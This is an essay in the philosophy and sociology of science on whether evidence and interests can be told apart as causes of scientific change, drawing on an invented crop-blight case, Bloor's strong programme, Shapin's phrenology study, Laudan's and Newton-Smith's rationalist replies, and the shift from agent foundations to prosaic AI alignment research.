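# Can evidence-based and interest-based explanations of scientific change be separated?

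## The two kinds of explanation and what it would mean to separate them

Historians, sociologists and philosophers disagree about how to explain why scientists change their views. In an evidence-based explanation, new observations or better arguments persuaded people. In an interest-based explanation, money, careers or politics favoured the new view. Scholars of science have long asked whether anyone can tell the two kinds of explanation apart, and people now ask this about research on artificial intelligence.

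An invented case illustrates the difficulty. Plant scientists are studying a crop blight. Most think it spreads through the soil (theory A), but a few think an insect carries it (theory B). Over the next six years, several groups report that plots under fine netting stay healthy while open plots beside them sicken, which favours B. During that time, a company that sells insecticide also starts a large grant programme for work on B. By the end, nearly everyone accepts B. Its supporters attribute the shift to the netting trials, while the few remaining supporters of A attribute it to the grants.

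An evidence-based explanation of this change cites observations, results or arguments that bear on whether B is true. An interest-based explanation cites what people or institutions stood to gain, such as money, status, power or political advantage. Neither kind of explanation settles whether B is true, because evidence can mislead a whole field for a while, and a company can pay for work on a theory that happens to be correct.

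The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, defines interests in terms of goals: something is in a person's interest if, given how the world is, it would help her reach a goal she already has. People can therefore be wrong about their interests, and interests can be unselfish because goals can be. Money helps with nearly any goal, so nearly everyone has some interest in it. A critic who looks for a financial interest behind a change of view will therefore usually find one, which perhaps makes interest-based explanations too easy to come by.

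Ylikoski guards against this by distinguishing actions that merely serve an interest from actions taken in pursuit of it. If a researcher adopts B because of the trials and then discovers that B also pays better, the switch served her interest, but the interest does not explain the switch. The same caution applies to evidence, though people remember it less often. If the trials were sound but nobody who changed sides had heard of them, the trials do not explain the change either.

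The word "interest" has also caused much needless dispute. Ylikoski observes that scientists use it for goals other than knowledge, usually as a complaint, while sociologists of science use it for any goal that guides research, including accurate prediction. In the sociologists' sense, a researcher who accepts whatever result the netting trials give is also acting on an interest, so the question of whether evidence and interest can be separated is settled by definition. The question is substantive only in the narrower sense, which covers money, status, power and advantage.

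### Three things to explain

"The field went over to B" can mean that researchers came to believe B, that they started to work on B, or that they changed their view of what a good study looks like.

Beliefs are the hardest of these for money to influence directly. Nobody can decide to believe that an insect carries the blight just because a grant depends on it. Ylikoski makes this point and contrasts personal belief with public acceptance, which is voluntary. A scientist can choose when, where and how firmly to endorse B in print, and can do so without being convinced. Historians mostly work from these endorsements, so a claim about what a field "believed" is often an inference from what its members were willing to endorse.

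Interests affect the choice of topic much more directly than they affect belief. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it without committing to its truth. A laboratory may pursue B for the grant while its members think A is more likely to be true. This is not improper, since funders offer grants to steer what people work on. Evidence also affects the choice of topic, but less directly, because a topic is neither true nor false. The netting trials give someone a reason to study insects only if she also judges that insect work is now likely to produce results.

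Standards of good work are easy to overlook. Before the change, referees asked for soil assays. Afterwards they ask for a netted control plot, and the main journal rejects soil papers it would once have printed. A change of standards has lasting effects because it determines which later results researchers in the field will see. Ylikoski counts standards and conventions among the institutions that scientists create and maintain, and he mentions the sociologist Harry Collins, who set out to explain why Italian and American groups collaborating on gravitational waves had different cultures of evidence.

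Suppose the blight researchers moved to insect work in the second year, when the grants arrived, and came to believe B in the fourth, after the trials. Suppose they then rewrote their standards in the sixth year, when people trained on netted plots became the referees. The question "was it the evidence or the money?" then has no single answer. Two historians who give opposite answers may both be right, if one is explaining the move to insect work and the other the change in belief.

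### Four meanings of "they cannot be separated"

People who say that evidence and interests cannot be separated may be making any of four claims, and they do not always say which.

One is conceptual: interests have already helped to settle what counts as evidence. In the blight case, somebody has to decide whether a netted plot is "healthy". If most of its plants carry some infected tissue but give a normal harvest, a grower would call it healthy and a plant pathologist might not. The plot supports B on the grower's usage but counts against it on the pathologist's. The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor make a general argument for this, called finitism. They argue that past uses of a word never fully fix its next use, so people have to judge new cases, and their goals and interests inform the judgement. If they are right, even someone who knew every fact could not give an explanation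 by evidence alone. But "goals and interests" has the sociologists' wide sense here, so the argument shows only that some goal guided the judgement about the plots. Showing that the goal was selling insecticide takes further work.

On the more modest causal claim, evidence and interests are distinct, but each has its effect through the other. The company's money may have paid for the netting trials that changed people's minds, or an early result in favour of B may have persuaded the company that B was worth paying for. Ylikoski describes a common pattern in which a researcher's interests lead her to pursue one line of inquiry rather than others, and she then forms her beliefs on whatever evidence she finds there. She need not reason badly at any point. A historian can describe every step in such a chain and identify which steps involve money and which involve evidence, but she cannot credit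 the whole change to one and dismiss the other.

A historian might instead grant that either the evidence or the money caused the change, but say that nobody can now find out which. This is a claim about knowledge. Ylikoski points out that an analyst who wants to know which of a person's several interests moved her needs occasions on which those interests conflicted. Similarly, to separate evidence from money, the historian needs laboratories that saw the trials but had no access to the grants, or that took the grants before any trial had reported. If every laboratory had both at once, the historian has nothing to compare. That lack is accidental, and could be remedied if the historian found a box of letters or a neighbouring country where the company never did business.

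The remaining claim is that whoever offers the explanation has a stake in it. Ylikoski, drawing on the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay, describes how scientists in a dispute assume their own views need no special explanation and attribute their opponents' views to career interests, incompetence or temperament, often to discredit them. He quotes the geologist Edward Bullard, who says that professionals resist an unorthodox idea because they have learnt to read their data in the old way and have prepared lectures on it, and changing course would mean admitting that they had wasted part of their youth. Bullard's description is shrewd and may well be correct, but it is also what supporters of any unorthodox idea would like to be true of the orthodox. Such a stake is a reason to check what someone asserts, but not a reason to think it false. Ylikoski notes that scientists also sometimes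 describe both sides of a dispute as reasonable and blame the disagreement on insufficient data.

Small changes to the blight case show that these claims can come apart. Let the company pay for the trials, and let every researcher keep an honest diary of what she believed and why. The causal claim is then true, while the claim about knowledge is false, because anyone who reads the diaries can follow the money to the trials and the trials to the beliefs. Now let a public research station run the trials without a penny from the company, let the company give out its grants separately, and burn the diaries. Evidence and money no longer work through each other, so the causal claim fails, yet nobody can tell which of them moved the field. In both versions the only people who care enough to write the history may be the company and the defeated soil theorists. The claim about speakers then holds,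 diaries or no diaries. And if both camps had agreed on what a healthy plot is before the company took any notice of the blight, the conceptual claim loses much of its force, even where the company paid for the trials. (A finitist would reply that somebody still had to apply the agreed definition.)

This matters because people infer one claim from another that doesn't support it. For example, someone shows that the company paid for the trials, which is a point about causes, and concludes that nobody can know whether the results persuaded anyone. Or someone shows that a critic of the company has a grudge and concludes that the grants had no effect.

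### A real case: AI alignment

One such dispute is between agent foundations and prosaic alignment, two approaches to AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Agent foundations researchers use mathematics and philosophy to seek a general theory of goal-directed agents before relying on particular AI methods. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, one practitioner compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's *Principia* and acknowledges that the field does not have it yet. Another essay, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, describes the work as studying a real phenomenon, agents, almost exclusively through mathematics. Prosaic alignment researchers assume that advanced AI will come from extending known methods such as deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks on data. The best-known early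 advocate of this approach was Paul Christiano, who had written agent foundations papers himself. A typical product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and engineers train the model to give more of the kind that people prefer.

Prosaic work came to dominate the field around and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, though the shift had begun earlier. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, dates its start to around OpenAI's founding in 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, turned to engineering-heavy work between 2017 and 2020, and has since put policy and communications first. It closed its agent foundations team in 2024, as Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after losing his job there. *AI Safety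 Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has about 604 full-time posts, 8 of them in the active groups listed under agent foundations. The estimate is rough and leaves out most of the company staff who adjust models after their initial training, a group that Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* puts at more than 500. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the main-track papers of ten conferences and found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so agent foundations went from about 6 papers to about 8, and its share fell because the rest of the field grew. These counts leave out forum posts, where much agent foundations research appears, and because they measure what people work on, they don't show whether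 anyone changed their mind. AI research in general also shifted in these years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 5 papers on large language models in 2022 and 447 in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

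## The strong programme: the same types of cause for true and false beliefs

In the 1970s a group of sociologists and historians at the University of Edinburgh proposed what they called the strong programme, which explains true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. They argued that it is bad method for a historian who believes that insects carry the blight to write that the netting trials persuaded the supporters of theory B, while habit and pride held back the supporters of theory A, even when the historian is right about the blight.

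The group was not hostile to science. David Bloor, its leading theorist, said in an interview with Briatte (2007) that David Edge, who made the appointments, had trained as a radio astronomer. Bloor thought the outcome would have been very different with people who opposed science, or who cared more about meaning than about causes. He wanted sociologists to study scientific belief much as scientists study anything else.

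The group objected to a division of labour that most scholars took for granted. Steven Shapin (1995), a historian who worked in the group, recalls in *Here and Everywhere* an earlier consensus that sociologists could explain scientific errors but not genuine scientific knowledge. The philosopher Imre Lakatos defended this division openly. According to Shahryari (2021) in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, Lakatos wanted historians to reconstruct as much of science as they could as a series of rational steps, and to use psychological and social causes only to explain the rest. Bloor complained that in such accounts "logic, rationality and truth appear to be their own explanation".

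### The four tenets

Bloor set out four requirements for a sociology of knowledge in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976, second edition 1991), which the philosopher Martin Kusch quotes in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*. It should be causal, looking for the conditions that bring beliefs about. It should be impartial, explaining both true and false beliefs, both rational and irrational ones, and both successes and failures. It should be symmetrical, using the same types of cause for both sides of each division. It should also be reflexive, so that sociologists can explain their own beliefs in the same way. Otherwise, Bloor wrote in a passage reproduced in the lecture slides *The 'strong programme' and scientific anti-realism*, sociology would be "a standing refutation of its own theories".

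Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. A historian who attributes theory B's success to the trials and theory A's survival to pride is impartial, because she explains both beliefs. But she breaks the symmetry principle, because she uses different types of cause for the belief she shares and the one she rejects.

Shahryari notes Bloor's insistence that symmetry requires the same kinds of cause for true and false beliefs, and that the particular causes will usually differ. Critics often take symmetry to require more than this. An optician explains both good and bad eyesight by the shape of the eye, although the shapes are different. Kusch reports an example from the philosopher Tim Lewens in which even the process inside the believer is the same. Two people with equally good eyesight each look into a different room. One room is an ordinary cube, and the other is an Ames room, a distorted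 room built to look like an ordinary one. The first person forms a true belief about the room's shape and the second forms a false one, but a neurologist would give the same account of both.

Symmetry also does not exclude non-social causes. Bloor already allows in his causal tenet that other types of cause will help produce beliefs, and Kusch quotes a later paper in which Bloor writes that non-social nature "plays a central role in the formation of belief". Sick plants belong as much in the explanation of theory A as in that of theory B, since both camps were looking at them.

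Finally, someone can accept symmetry without thinking that all beliefs are equally good. In a 1982 essay discussed on the philosophy website Future Based, Barry Barnes and Bloor propose an "equivalence postulate", which puts beliefs on a par only with respect to what makes them credible to the people who hold them. Barnes and Bloor do hold relativist views about justification, and many readers have confused these views with the tenets. But Kusch points out that the tenets contain no claim about relativism, so a reader who thinks that some theories really are better than others need not reject the tenets for that reason.

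Bloor also reserved the word "knowledge" for what a community collectively endorses and called the views of lone individuals mere belief. This lets a sociologist identify what a field accepted in a given year, and so what needs explaining, without first judging whether the field was right. On this usage, theory A counted as knowledge before the netting trials and theory B did after them. Most philosophers would find the usage odd, since they take knowledge to be true by definition.

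### The argument from method

Suppose a historian first decides which beliefs were true or rational, then looks for evidence behind those and for money, pride or politics behind the rest. She will attribute the beliefs she approves of to evidence and the others to interests, and she may conclude that evidence leads scientists to the truth while interests lead them astray. Her history doesn't support that conclusion, because her method would have produced the same pattern whatever had actually happened. In Bloor's words, as Shahryari quotes them, the causes in such a history "come to reflect the pattern of these evaluations".

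A historian who reads only the losing side's grant files will find money only on that side. A doctor who asked only her sick patients whether they smoked would make the same mistake. She would find smokers only among the sick, and couldn't tell from this whether smoking is linked to illness.

The trouble gets worse when scientists change their verdict. Suppose that ten years after the field adopted theory B, new work shows that a soil fungus causes the blight after all, and that the nets had protected the plots by stopping rain from splashing infected soil onto the leaves. The historian now has to rewrite her book, even though no letter or notebook from the period has changed. She explains the field's error by the insecticide company's grants, which played no part in her first version, and credits the soil theorists with respect for the evidence where she had called them stubborn. Shahryari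 takes the reasoning behind symmetry to be that present-day theories are too open to revision to determine which kind of explanation a past belief should get.

This is a strong argument, but it supports less than the tenet says. It gives historians a reason to search for every type of cause on both sides. A historian who went through the grant files and laboratory notebooks of both camps with equal care might still find that the trials persuaded one camp and that money held back the other. Bloor's wording, that the same types of cause explain both true and false beliefs, rules out such an asymmetrical finding in advance. To defend that wording, he must also claim that reasons are themselves a kind of social cause.

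The argument also works better against historians who sort beliefs by truth than against those who sort them by rationality. Whether a researcher was rational to accept theory B depends partly on what she had read by then, and the truth of the theory has no bearing on what she had read.

### Phrenology in Edinburgh

Shapin's research on phrenology is one of the programme's best-known case studies. Phrenologists believed that the mind consists of some 27 to 35 innate faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that a larger organ meant a stronger faculty. They also believed that the skull follows the contours of the brain, so they thought they could read a person's character from the shape of the head. Franz Josef Gall and Caspar Spurzheim developed the doctrine in continental Europe from the late eighteenth century.

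George Combe, an Edinburgh lawyer, founded the city's Phrenological Society with his brother in 1820. Over the next fifteen years enthusiasts set up more than forty other societies in Britain, according to *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society* (2002). Combe's book on the constitution of man, published in 1828, sold many hundreds of thousands of copies. Middle-class and working-class readers could follow it, and it offered the prospect of self-improvement. Much of the opposition came from people of higher social standing. The philosopher Sir William Hamilton read papers against phrenology to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1825 and 1826, and *Hamilton on Phrenology* quotes a Tory magazine that credited him with showing that phrenology's doctrines led to fatalism, materialism and atheism. Hamilton also concluded that phrenology was not a science, but the objections the magazine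 picked out concern the effects of believing in it and have no bearing on whether the brain contains separate organs.

Kusch describes Shapin's paper "Homo Phrenologicus" (1979) in detail. Anthropologists had found that people in societies without writing gather knowledge of nature partly to predict and control events, to defend or attack a social order, and to make sense of their own situation. Shapin argues that the same interests sustained phrenology. Its supporters came from the middle and lower middle classes, who were rising as trade and industry weakened the old landed aristocracy. Phrenology suited them in several ways. Traditional philosophers recognised six mental faculties, but phrenologists listed many more, which gave a natural basis for a greater variety of professions. One new faculty, "conscientiousness", by which people compared their standing with that of others, made sense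 of a more competitive society. Phrenologists also made a bodily organ the seat of the mind, whereas traditional philosophers drew a sharp line between spirit, which stood for the governing elite, and body, which stood for the workforce.

The phrenologists were curious about the brain, and Shapin does not treat them as frauds or fools. They mapped its folds, noticed that most of its mass consists of fibres, and were the first to recognise that its grey and white matter have different functions. Davie recounts in *La Vie des idées* (2015) that Combe accepted phrenology after watching Spurzheim dissect a brain, and that he also credited his own later observations.

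Scientists have abandoned the phrenologists' claim that bumps on the skull reveal a person's hope or firmness, but they have kept the idea that particular functions belong to particular parts of the brain. Science Focus' *Phrenology* describes how French scientists rejected that idea in favour of the view that the brain acts as an indivisible whole, which they had taken from Descartes' philosophy and not from any experiment. Then, in the early 1860s, the surgeon Paul Broca studied stroke patients who had difficulty speaking and found damage in the same region of the left frontal brain in all of them.

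The case for symmetry is most persuasive here. An Edinburgh phrenologist in 1825 held a single doctrine, which said that the brain had separate organs and that the shape of the skull revealed a person's character. He had learned both beliefs from the same teachers, and both suited the same hopes for his class. A historian who explained the first belief by dissections and the second by social ambition would be relying on a distinction that Broca's studies of patients helped to establish nearly forty years later. Shapin gives one explanation for both beliefs. A rationalist might answer that the evidence for reading skulls was already weaker than the evidence for separate organs. Perhaps it was, but the historian would have to show this from what people knew in 1825, and show that the difference affected what they believed.

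In his first paper on the subject, *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh* (1975), Shapin set out to explain why the conflict took the course it did. Cantor (1975), in *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*, accepted much of the history but denied that Shapin had explained the debate in social terms. Class interests may well explain why phrenology appealed more to lawyers and tradesmen than to landowners, but they explain less well why those lawyers and tradesmen chose it over other doctrines friendly to commerce and self-improvement. The historian John van Wyhe has since argued that many people who took up phrenology did not use it to call for reform, and that some used it for conservative causes, which makes the link between the doctrine and one class's programme looser than Shapin suggested.

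Shapin's study also does less to undermine the separation of evidence from interests than its reputation suggests. Kusch stresses that Shapin never presents social interest as the only cause, and that the phrenologists' observations of the brain were causes too. Shapin classes those observations under an interest in prediction and control, but that is an interest only in the sociologists' broad sense. His explanation still includes both observation and class interest, and a reader can tell them apart.

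### The argument from underdetermination

Phrenology might be a special case because its evidence was thin. Sociologists of science have appealed to underdetermination, the thesis that the available evidence is compatible with more than one theory, to argue that something besides evidence influences even the best physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls such appeals common and often casual.

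The argument starts from the claim that several theories always fit the evidence scientists have. Scientists still settle on one. The evidence cannot explain this choice, since it also fits the other theories. Something else must, and the obvious candidates are the scientists' training, traditions and interests.

The blight case shows why people find this convincing. After the netting trials, a soil theorist can say that the nets kept infected soil from splashing onto the plants. With this addition, Theory A fits every healthy plot. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine pointed out that a theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, a scientist can keep the theory and change one of those assumptions. According to Shahryari, Bloor builds on this by arguing, with Barnes, that an observation is evidence for something only against a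 background of assumptions, which vary between communities. Bloor treats criteria such as simplicity in the same way. If scientists choose the simpler theory, a sociologist can still ask why they adopted simplicity as a criterion, and Bloor's answer is the consensus of the experts. In his view, the experts' tradition also limits which ways of saving a threatened theory they will accept.

Larry Laudan attacks the argument in *Demystifying Underdetermination*. He argues that the claim that several theories "fit" the evidence can mean very different things. The weakest thesis is that any finite body of evidence follows logically from indefinitely many theories that contradict each other. Almost nobody disputes this, but two theories can both entail the evidence without being equally well supported by it. A stronger thesis is that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival. That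 may be true, but the rival could be one that nobody has thought of, in which case scientists can still rank the theories they have. The strongest thesis is that every theory has as much support as any of its rivals, which would mean that evidence could never favour one theory over another. Laudan finds no good argument for it, and he thinks its defenders retreat to the weakest thesis when challenged.

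The soil theorist's addition makes theory A compatible with the trials, but it does not make A as well supported as B. Someone can release insects inside the nets, where no soil splashes in from outside. If those plots sicken, the soil theorist needs another addition, whose only merit is that it saves the theory.

Laudan also offers a historical counterexample. In the early eighteenth century, followers of Newton expected the rotating earth to bulge at the equator, while followers of Descartes expected a perfect sphere or one stretched towards the poles. Both sides accepted the same surveying methods, and the Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to measure the earth's shape. The scientists who assembled the results mostly sympathised with the Cartesian side, but they agreed with everyone else that the earth is wider at the equator. Laudan suggests that they followed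 a simple rule: if two theories make conflicting predictions, and a test presupposes neither of them, accept the theory whose prediction comes out right. He says that the evidence settled the choice between these two theories for anyone who accepted the rule, and that one such case refutes the claim that evidence never settles such a choice. He does not say that the measurements proved Newton's mechanics or ruled out every conceivable rival.

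He concedes that evidence sometimes doesn't settle which theory to choose. If astronomers had only the positions of the planets in the sky, and required only that a theory fit them, any observation that supported Copernicus would also support Ptolemy. But other kinds of observation can support one theory over the other.

Laudan also objects to the step from logic to causes. Underdetermination is a thesis about how statements relate to one another, and he argues that it implies nothing about what leads a scientist to believe one of them. The philosopher Mary Hesse had called it "only a short step" from underdetermination to a social explanation of scientists' criteria. Laudan replies that she treats everything beyond deductive logic as social, which leaves no room for good reasoning that falls short of proof. He finds a similar mistake in Bloor, who observes that scientists sometimes change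 their theories without new evidence and sometimes keep them in spite of it. Both observations are correct, but on Laudan's reading Bloor infers from them that scientists may reasonably believe whatever they like, regardless of the evidence. That is like arguing that surgery is never the right treatment for gallstones because it is neither always necessary nor always sufficient to cure them.

Shahryari thinks that this misreads Bloor, who neither reduces rationality to deduction nor separates beliefs from evidence. Logic and causes may also be more closely related than Laudan suggests. Suppose that the evidence supported two theories equally, and that everyone in a field weighed it correctly and still chose the same one. Their weighing of the evidence could not explain why they chose that theory over the other, so something else must have caused the choice. A historian could therefore infer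 something about causes from a strong enough thesis about evidential support, at least where scientists reason well, but she could not infer that the other cause was social, since the field might have kept whichever theory came first.

Samir Okasha (2000), in *The underdetermination of theory by data and the "strong programme"*, concluded that Laudan's reply fails, as does one that the philosopher J. R. Brown published in 1989. He still rejected the sociologists' argument, because some versions of underdetermination are trivial and others substantive, and nobody has shown that the version the argument needs is true. Jones (2000), in *Underdetermination and the explanation of theory-acceptance*, answered that Okasha's criticism of the sociologists was too mild, because even if a theory is underdetermined, there is good reason to doubt that its acceptance needs a sociological explanation. These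 critics all reject the argument but disagree about where it fails. Okasha's diagnosis seems safer because it requires no general view about how reasons and causes are related.

Many theories of the mind would have flattered the Edinburgh middle class, so if evidence cannot explain a choice when it fits several theories, neither can class interest. A sociologist can reasonably answer that evidence and interest may together single out a theory when neither would do so alone. But this answer makes evidence part of the explanation, and the sociologist then has to show in each case that the evidence alone did not settle the choice.

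The relevant rivals are the theories that scientists were considering at the time, not every theory that someone could invent. If a blight researcher endorsed theory B before there were results from any netting trial, the evidence had not yet settled the question, and a historian has good reason to look for a further cause, possibly the grants. Underdetermination gives the historian no such reason when a researcher changed sides after the trials. She should still check the grant files, because the argument from method applies to both researchers and does not depend on underdetermination.

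## The rationalist reply: good reasons explain belief, and social causes explain the rest

Rationalists reply that when someone adopts a belief for good reasons, those reasons explain it, and that social causes explain only other beliefs. In the blight dispute, a rationalist would say that the netting trials explain why most researchers switched to theory B, and would look for pride, grants or old friendships only among researchers whose views the trials do not explain, such as those who still held theory A afterwards. Rationalists gave up part of this position under criticism, and the part they kept is easier to defend.

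### Internal and external history

Lakatos gives the best-known version of this reply in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970), where he calls the two sides of the division internal and external history. Internal history is whatever a historian can reconstruct as rational using a methodology, meaning a philosophical theory of what makes one scientific theory better than another. External history is the rest, which he leaves to psychology and sociology. External history is empirical, while internal history is normative because the historian has to judge which moves were good.

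Lakatos recognised that the boundary between explanation by good reasons and explanation by social causes depends on the historian's methodology. In *The Rationality of Science*, Newton-Smith (1981) gives the example of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who counted only fit with observation and experiment as evidence, and so had to explain Isaac Newton's belief in absolute space by something outside science. A historian who also counts fit with philosophical theories as evidence might find the same belief reasonable on the evidence of the time. The two could agree on every fact about Newton and still disagree about which kind of explanation his belief needs.

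Lakatos thought that a better theory of rationality would explain more of what had been left to external history, and he regarded sweeping social explanations as a sign that the historian's theory of rationality was weak. This has some merit as advice to historians. Newton-Smith compares two accounts of the success of Einstein's special theory of relativity. Lewis Feuer attributes it to a social climate that was ready for something new, whatever its merits, and emphasises the revolutionary atmosphere of Zurich. Elie Zahar attributes it to physicists' gradual realisation that the theory was better than its rivals, and leaves out the social climate. Anyone who settled for Feuer's account without looking at the physics would have stopped too early. But a historian can make almost any episode rational by loosening the theory of rationality, so judging methodologies only by how much of the past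 they make rational would always favour the most permissive.

### Laudan's rule and the three symmetries

Larry Laudan made the division into a rule in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Under his "arationality assumption", sociologists may explain a belief if, and only if, its rational merits do not explain it. When a thinker does what is rational, he wrote, "we need inquire no further into the causes of his action". Newton-Smith sums up the rule as "sociology is only for deviants" and compares it to Newtonian mechanics. Physicists cite a force to explain why a body speeds up or turns, but not why it keeps moving steadily in a straight line, and Laudan's rule likewise requires no social cause for rational belief.

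Under this rule, sociologists may still explain why a scientist accepted the weaker of two research traditions, or chose one of two equally good ones. They may also explain why scientists gave a problem more weight than it deserved. Laudan thought class, nationality and finance were especially likely to influence such misjudgments.

To apply the rule, a historian needs to know what rational merits are. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, sets out Laudan's answer: the number and importance of the empirical problems a theory solves, minus the number and importance of its anomalies and conceptual problems. An anomaly is a problem that the theory has not solved but a rival has, and an internal contradiction is one kind of conceptual problem. The netting results therefore count twice in the blight dispute, as a solved problem for B and an anomaly for A. Moser objects that the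 definition is circular, because Laudan defines a rational choice as one that improves problem-solving, but scientists need standards of rationality to tell whether they have solved a problem. If he is right, a historian who applies the rule relies on some other account of good reasons, which Laudan does not give.

In "The Pseudo-Science of Science?" (1981), Laudan divided Bloor's symmetry principle into three claims. Epistemic symmetry is the claim that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs. Rational symmetry is the same claim about rational and irrational beliefs, and pragmatic symmetry is the same claim about successful and unsuccessful ones. One can accept some of these claims and reject others, and Laudan's target was rational symmetry. He had little reason to reject epistemic symmetry, since in his theory of science a theory's truth has no bearing on whether it solves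 a problem. He also had little reason to reject pragmatic symmetry where success came late, because a theory's later success cannot explain why people adopted it earlier.

*Bad Arguments Against a Good Case* (Fehér 1996) reconstructs Laudan's argument. Laudan counts a belief as rational if the believer can give reasons for it and can show that she had them before she adopted it. Such a belief comes from deliberation, so a historian can explain it by citing that deliberation and the background beliefs that went into it. An irrational belief has no deliberation behind it, so the historian must cite something else. Laudan concludes that different types of cause explain the two kinds of belief, since they arise in different ways.

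### The replies from Bloor and Fehér

Bloor replied in "The Strengths of the Strong Programme", where, as Fehér reports, he accused Laudan of changing the meaning of "rationality". According to Bloor, Laudan first uses the word to describe how someone reached a belief, but later uses it to evaluate the belief. He also shifts from applying it to individuals to applying it to groups. Either change could mislead a historian of the blight. A soil theorist who reasons with great care from a mistaken report has deliberated, but a critic may still call her conclusion unreasonable. And a field may reach a sensible verdict because stubborn people on both sides forced each other to run better trials, so we can infer little from the group's good sense about how any one member came to her view.

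Fehér adds two objections of her own. One uses an example from Newton-Smith, in which someone living before Copernicus believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. If this counts as having a reason, then alchemists and creationists have reasons too, and hardly any beliefs remain for Laudan to call irrational. If only good reasons count, the belief is irrational, but the believer's thoughts about virtue still explain why she holds it. Since reasons explain the belief in both cases, Fehér concludes that Laudan has accidentally argued for a mirror image of Bloor's principle, in which rational and irrational beliefs have the same type of cause, namely reasons.

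This is awkward for Laudan, but it doesn't help sociologists much either, because it takes away their presumed claim to explain mistakes. In a related argument, Nola (2003), in *The Edinburgh connection II*, says that advocates of the strong programme overlooked an important model for explaining false, irrational and unsuccessful beliefs, and so set up a false opposition between philosophers' rational explanations and their own causal ones. The believer in seven planets illustrates how such an opposition can fail, since her belief is false and her reason is poor, yet a historian explains the belief by following her reasoning.

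The other objection is that standards of scientific rationality change over time, as Laudan concedes. Fehér gives the example of Kepler's idea that the moon's attraction causes the tides. Galileo dismissed it as irrational and preferred his own theory, which now seems badly supported. If the type of explanation depends on whether a belief is rational, historians must rewrite their accounts of both men whenever the standards change, much as the historian of the blight did when the soil fungus was discovered.

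This objection works against anyone who judges past beliefs by present standards, but it is weaker against a rationalist who asks what the believer knew and how she reasoned from it.

### Which asymmetry a rationalist needs

Newton-Smith had already rebuilt rationalism along these lines. He complains that Lakatos treats rationality as an invisible hand that guides scientists without their noticing. If a historian shows only that past scientists made the choice we consider right, she has not explained why they made it. Newton-Smith sets four conditions for a rational explanation of a change from one theory to another:

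1. The scientists had the goal that the historian's model assigns to them.
2. The new theory was better on the evidence then available.
3. The scientists saw that it was better.
4. Seeing this moved them to change.

The conditions also apply when a field fails to change. In the early 1800s Thomas Young proposed that light consists of waves, but most physicists continued to favour Newton's view that it consists of particles. Some historians blame hero-worship of Newton, Young's poor presentation, or an anonymous attack on him in the *Edinburgh Review*. A rationalist who disagrees must show that Young's theory was weaker on the evidence of the time and that the Newtonians recognised this, because a weakness they never noticed gave them no reason to reject the theory.

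Newton-Smith explains an individual's belief with a "minirat" account, short for "minimal rational". The historian finds the person's reasons and asks whether they supported the belief better than disbelief or suspended judgement, given the person's experience and other beliefs. The historian need not find the reasons convincing. For example, someone who thought that God had made the heavens and humankind to mirror each other might reasonably have inferred from the seven virtues that there were seven planets. People can still fail the test by holding beliefs that their own experience and other beliefs don't support.

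For most theoretical beliefs, then, a rationalist can agree with Bloor that neither a belief's truth nor the historian's opinion of it should determine the type of explanation. Newton-Smith makes an exception for simple perception. Two people believe they are sitting on chairs, but one is on the floor. A chair helps cause only the true belief. Lewens' example of the two rooms shows that the process inside the head can be the same in true and false perception, but the causes outside it may still differ.

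Newton-Smith makes another exception for progress. A historian can explain why blight researchers trusted netted plots without agreeing that netted plots are trustworthy. To explain why the researchers then became better at predicting outbreaks, she also has to say that the method was fairly good. Barnes would resist this, since he sees each change in science as a matter of agreement and denies that theories move towards a description of what really exists. But a historian who asks only why the field switched to B doesn't need to settle that dispute.

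An asymmetry remains between people who followed their reasons and people who did not. Newton-Smith thinks that even following reasons needs an explanation. He explains it by an interest that everyone shares in adjusting their beliefs to experience, since people who never did so would not survive for long. We rarely mention this interest because it is so obvious. When someone reasons badly, we want to know which other interest interfered. His example is a slave owner who believes that black people are less intelligent than white people, on much weaker evidence than he would demand for a similar claim about two breeds of horse. He holds the belief partly because it protects his supply of cheap labour.

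Sociologists can study why scientists have the goals they do, whether or not those goals lead them to work on the best theory. Newton-Smith imagines a young scientist who wants a permanent post and so works on his head of department's favourite theory, though he privately thinks it inferior. A sociologist can ask what led him to want the post, and also what leads other scientists to want to work on the best theory.

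### When good reasons do not produce the belief

A harder case is one in which the reasons are excellent but the belief does not depend on them. Suppose a rich landowner pays for a plant pathologist's laboratory. The pathologist reads the netting trials, checks the calculations and finds no fault in them, but she goes on believing theory A, which the landowner favours. Six months later he becomes convinced of theory B, that insects carry the blight. Within a week she believes it too, and she defends it by citing the trials. She is sincere, but she admires her patron and her convictions tend to follow his, so she would still believe A if he did.

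By Laudan's definition, her belief in B is rational, because she can give reasons for it and had those reasons before she adopted it. Under his rule, the historian should then look no further, and so credits the trials with a conversion that the landowner brought about. Lakatos's method fails in the same way, because a move from the worse-supported theory to the better-supported one fits into internal history.

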